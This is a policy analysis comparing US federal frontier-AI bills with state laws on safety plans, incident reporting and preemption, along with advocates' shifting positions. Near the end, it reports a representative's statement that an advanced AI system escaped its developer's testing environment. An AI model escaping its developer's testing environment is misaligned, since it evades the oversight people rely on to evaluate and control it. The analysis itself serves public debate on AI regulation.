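The federal duty to publish a safety plan applies only to frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. New York's duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI would have to publish a plan under New York law but not under federal law. Since the clause would override New York's requirement, no law would require that developer to publish one.

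The gap is larger for incident reports. The clause covers state reporting rules about "an AI model", but the federal duty covers only frontier models. A state probably could not require the developer of a smaller model to report that someone had stolen its weights.

The gaps could widen as training becomes more efficient. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with less computing. GAAIA was not clearly better. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said that the Secretary could update key definitions by rule, but the draft required the centre's director to recommend new definitions to Congress.

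A simple amendment would bar state requirements only for companies and models that the matching federal duty covers.

The clause also does not list direct safety requirements, such as a rule that a developer must build a particular safeguard into its models. Under the July wording, then, California could probably still set the baseline safety standards that Newsom's administration recommended in November. It could not make developers hire independent testers or obtain approval before a release, because the clause covers both. It also could not require them to disclose whether they met the standards, so it would have to find violations through subpoenas and tips.

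Developers would contest this reading. The bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company could argue that Congress therefore meant to stop all such obligations. If the sponsors mean to leave safety standards to the states, they could state this in one added sentence, which would make the trade much easier to accept for people worried about drift.

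### The two bills compared

| Term | GAAIA, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | New obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Preemption begins | On enactment | On enactment |
| Preemption ends | After three years | No end date |
| Federal duties end | After three years | No end date |
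| State attorneys general | Can sue after opting in; a federal suit freezes theirs | Same |
| State power returns if officials miss deadlines or funding falls short | No | No |
| Minimum quality rules for safety plans | Optional | Required within 180 days |
| Rules for licensing verifiers | Required, with no deadline of their own | Required within 180 days |
| Funding | $100 million a year authorised for three years, plus fees | No sum authorised; fees to cover registration |
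| States may exceed the federal rules | No | No |

The table compares bill texts, so it leaves out Trahan's November revisions and the rival SAFE AI Act, for which the sponsors had released only a summary and an outline.

Summaries are a poor guide to these terms. According to the official summary of the July bill, safety plans must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the section that requires developers to publish a plan doesn't mention those requirements, and the penalties apply to violations of that section. A court would probably read it together with the section that sets the requirements, but a developer whose plan fell short of them could argue that the penalties don't apply.

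The July bill doesn't clearly require a very large developer to make the fixes its verifier recommends. The developer has fourteen days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. One of the changes Trahan proposed in November would fill this gap by adding a power to order corrective actions. That would strengthen the text of the law, but its effect would depend on officials being willing to use the power.

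### Why companies reject a floor

A federal floor would make most of these safeguards unnecessary, because states could still use their own laws if Washington failed. Companies object that a floor would add a federal rulebook to the state ones without replacing any of them. The bill's sponsors agree, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The White House goes further and says states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

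The objection that developers would face fifty different state laws is weak against the laws already passed, because there are only three and they are similar. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's fifteen-day deadline. Large companies learned to handle state data-breach laws in the same way.

The case for a single federal standard becomes stronger if states begin to set safety standards. A company usually trains one model for the whole country. If California and New York required incompatible safeguards, no single model could satisfy both. Even if the rules were compatible, the strictest state would in practice decide what everyone else could use, and voters in Ohio would have no say.

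Congress could meet much of this objection by treating administrative rules and safety standards differently. Uniform forms, deadlines and definitions would save companies work with little harm to the public, and states could still enforce them through identical laws of their own. States could remain free to set stricter safety standards until Congress had set its own. Companies would still dislike that arrangement, because strict state standards are a large part of what they want preemption to prevent.

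### How advocates' positions changed

Bullock judged GAAIA net-negative as written. A few weeks later he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, the Office of Lori Trahan's collection of reactions from the bill's first week. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said there that the revision was "meaningfully better than GAAIA" but that important issues remained. Leicht thought the bill was "actually worth going for", partly because federal verification would build government capacity quickly.

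A press release will favour praise, but other evidence also shows a shift. Public Knowledge moved from criticism to endorsement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against GAAIA, moved less far, publishing its view under the headline *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Some groups did not change their position. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025 and was still doing so in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC had once welcomed a privacy bill that preempted some state laws, so its opposition probably depends on the terms. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner in June that GAAIA traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Her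 complaint was mainly about children's safety, civil rights and consumer protection, which the July bill largely leaves to the states.

These changes give a rough test of whether distrust of Washington or the breadth of preemption mattered more. The president and the Commerce Secretary stayed the same between June and July. The sponsors removed the sunset and the authorised budget, which should have alarmed people who doubted federal follow-through. They also narrowed preemption, and support grew. That suggests breadth mattered more, consistent with Bullock's earlier prediction that most safety advocates would accept preemption limited to the frontier laws.

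This is an imperfect test because the sponsors also strengthened the federal duties. They shortened the deadline for incident reports from fifteen days to 72 hours, made the rules on safety plans compulsory and added the emergency powers. Events had also made a federal law look more urgent. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. People who commented within days may also not have noticed that the sunset was gone.

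Even the bill's supporters did not fully trust Washington to follow through. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. AVERI took the risk of poor follow-through seriously and treated it as a drafting problem that the sponsors could fix.
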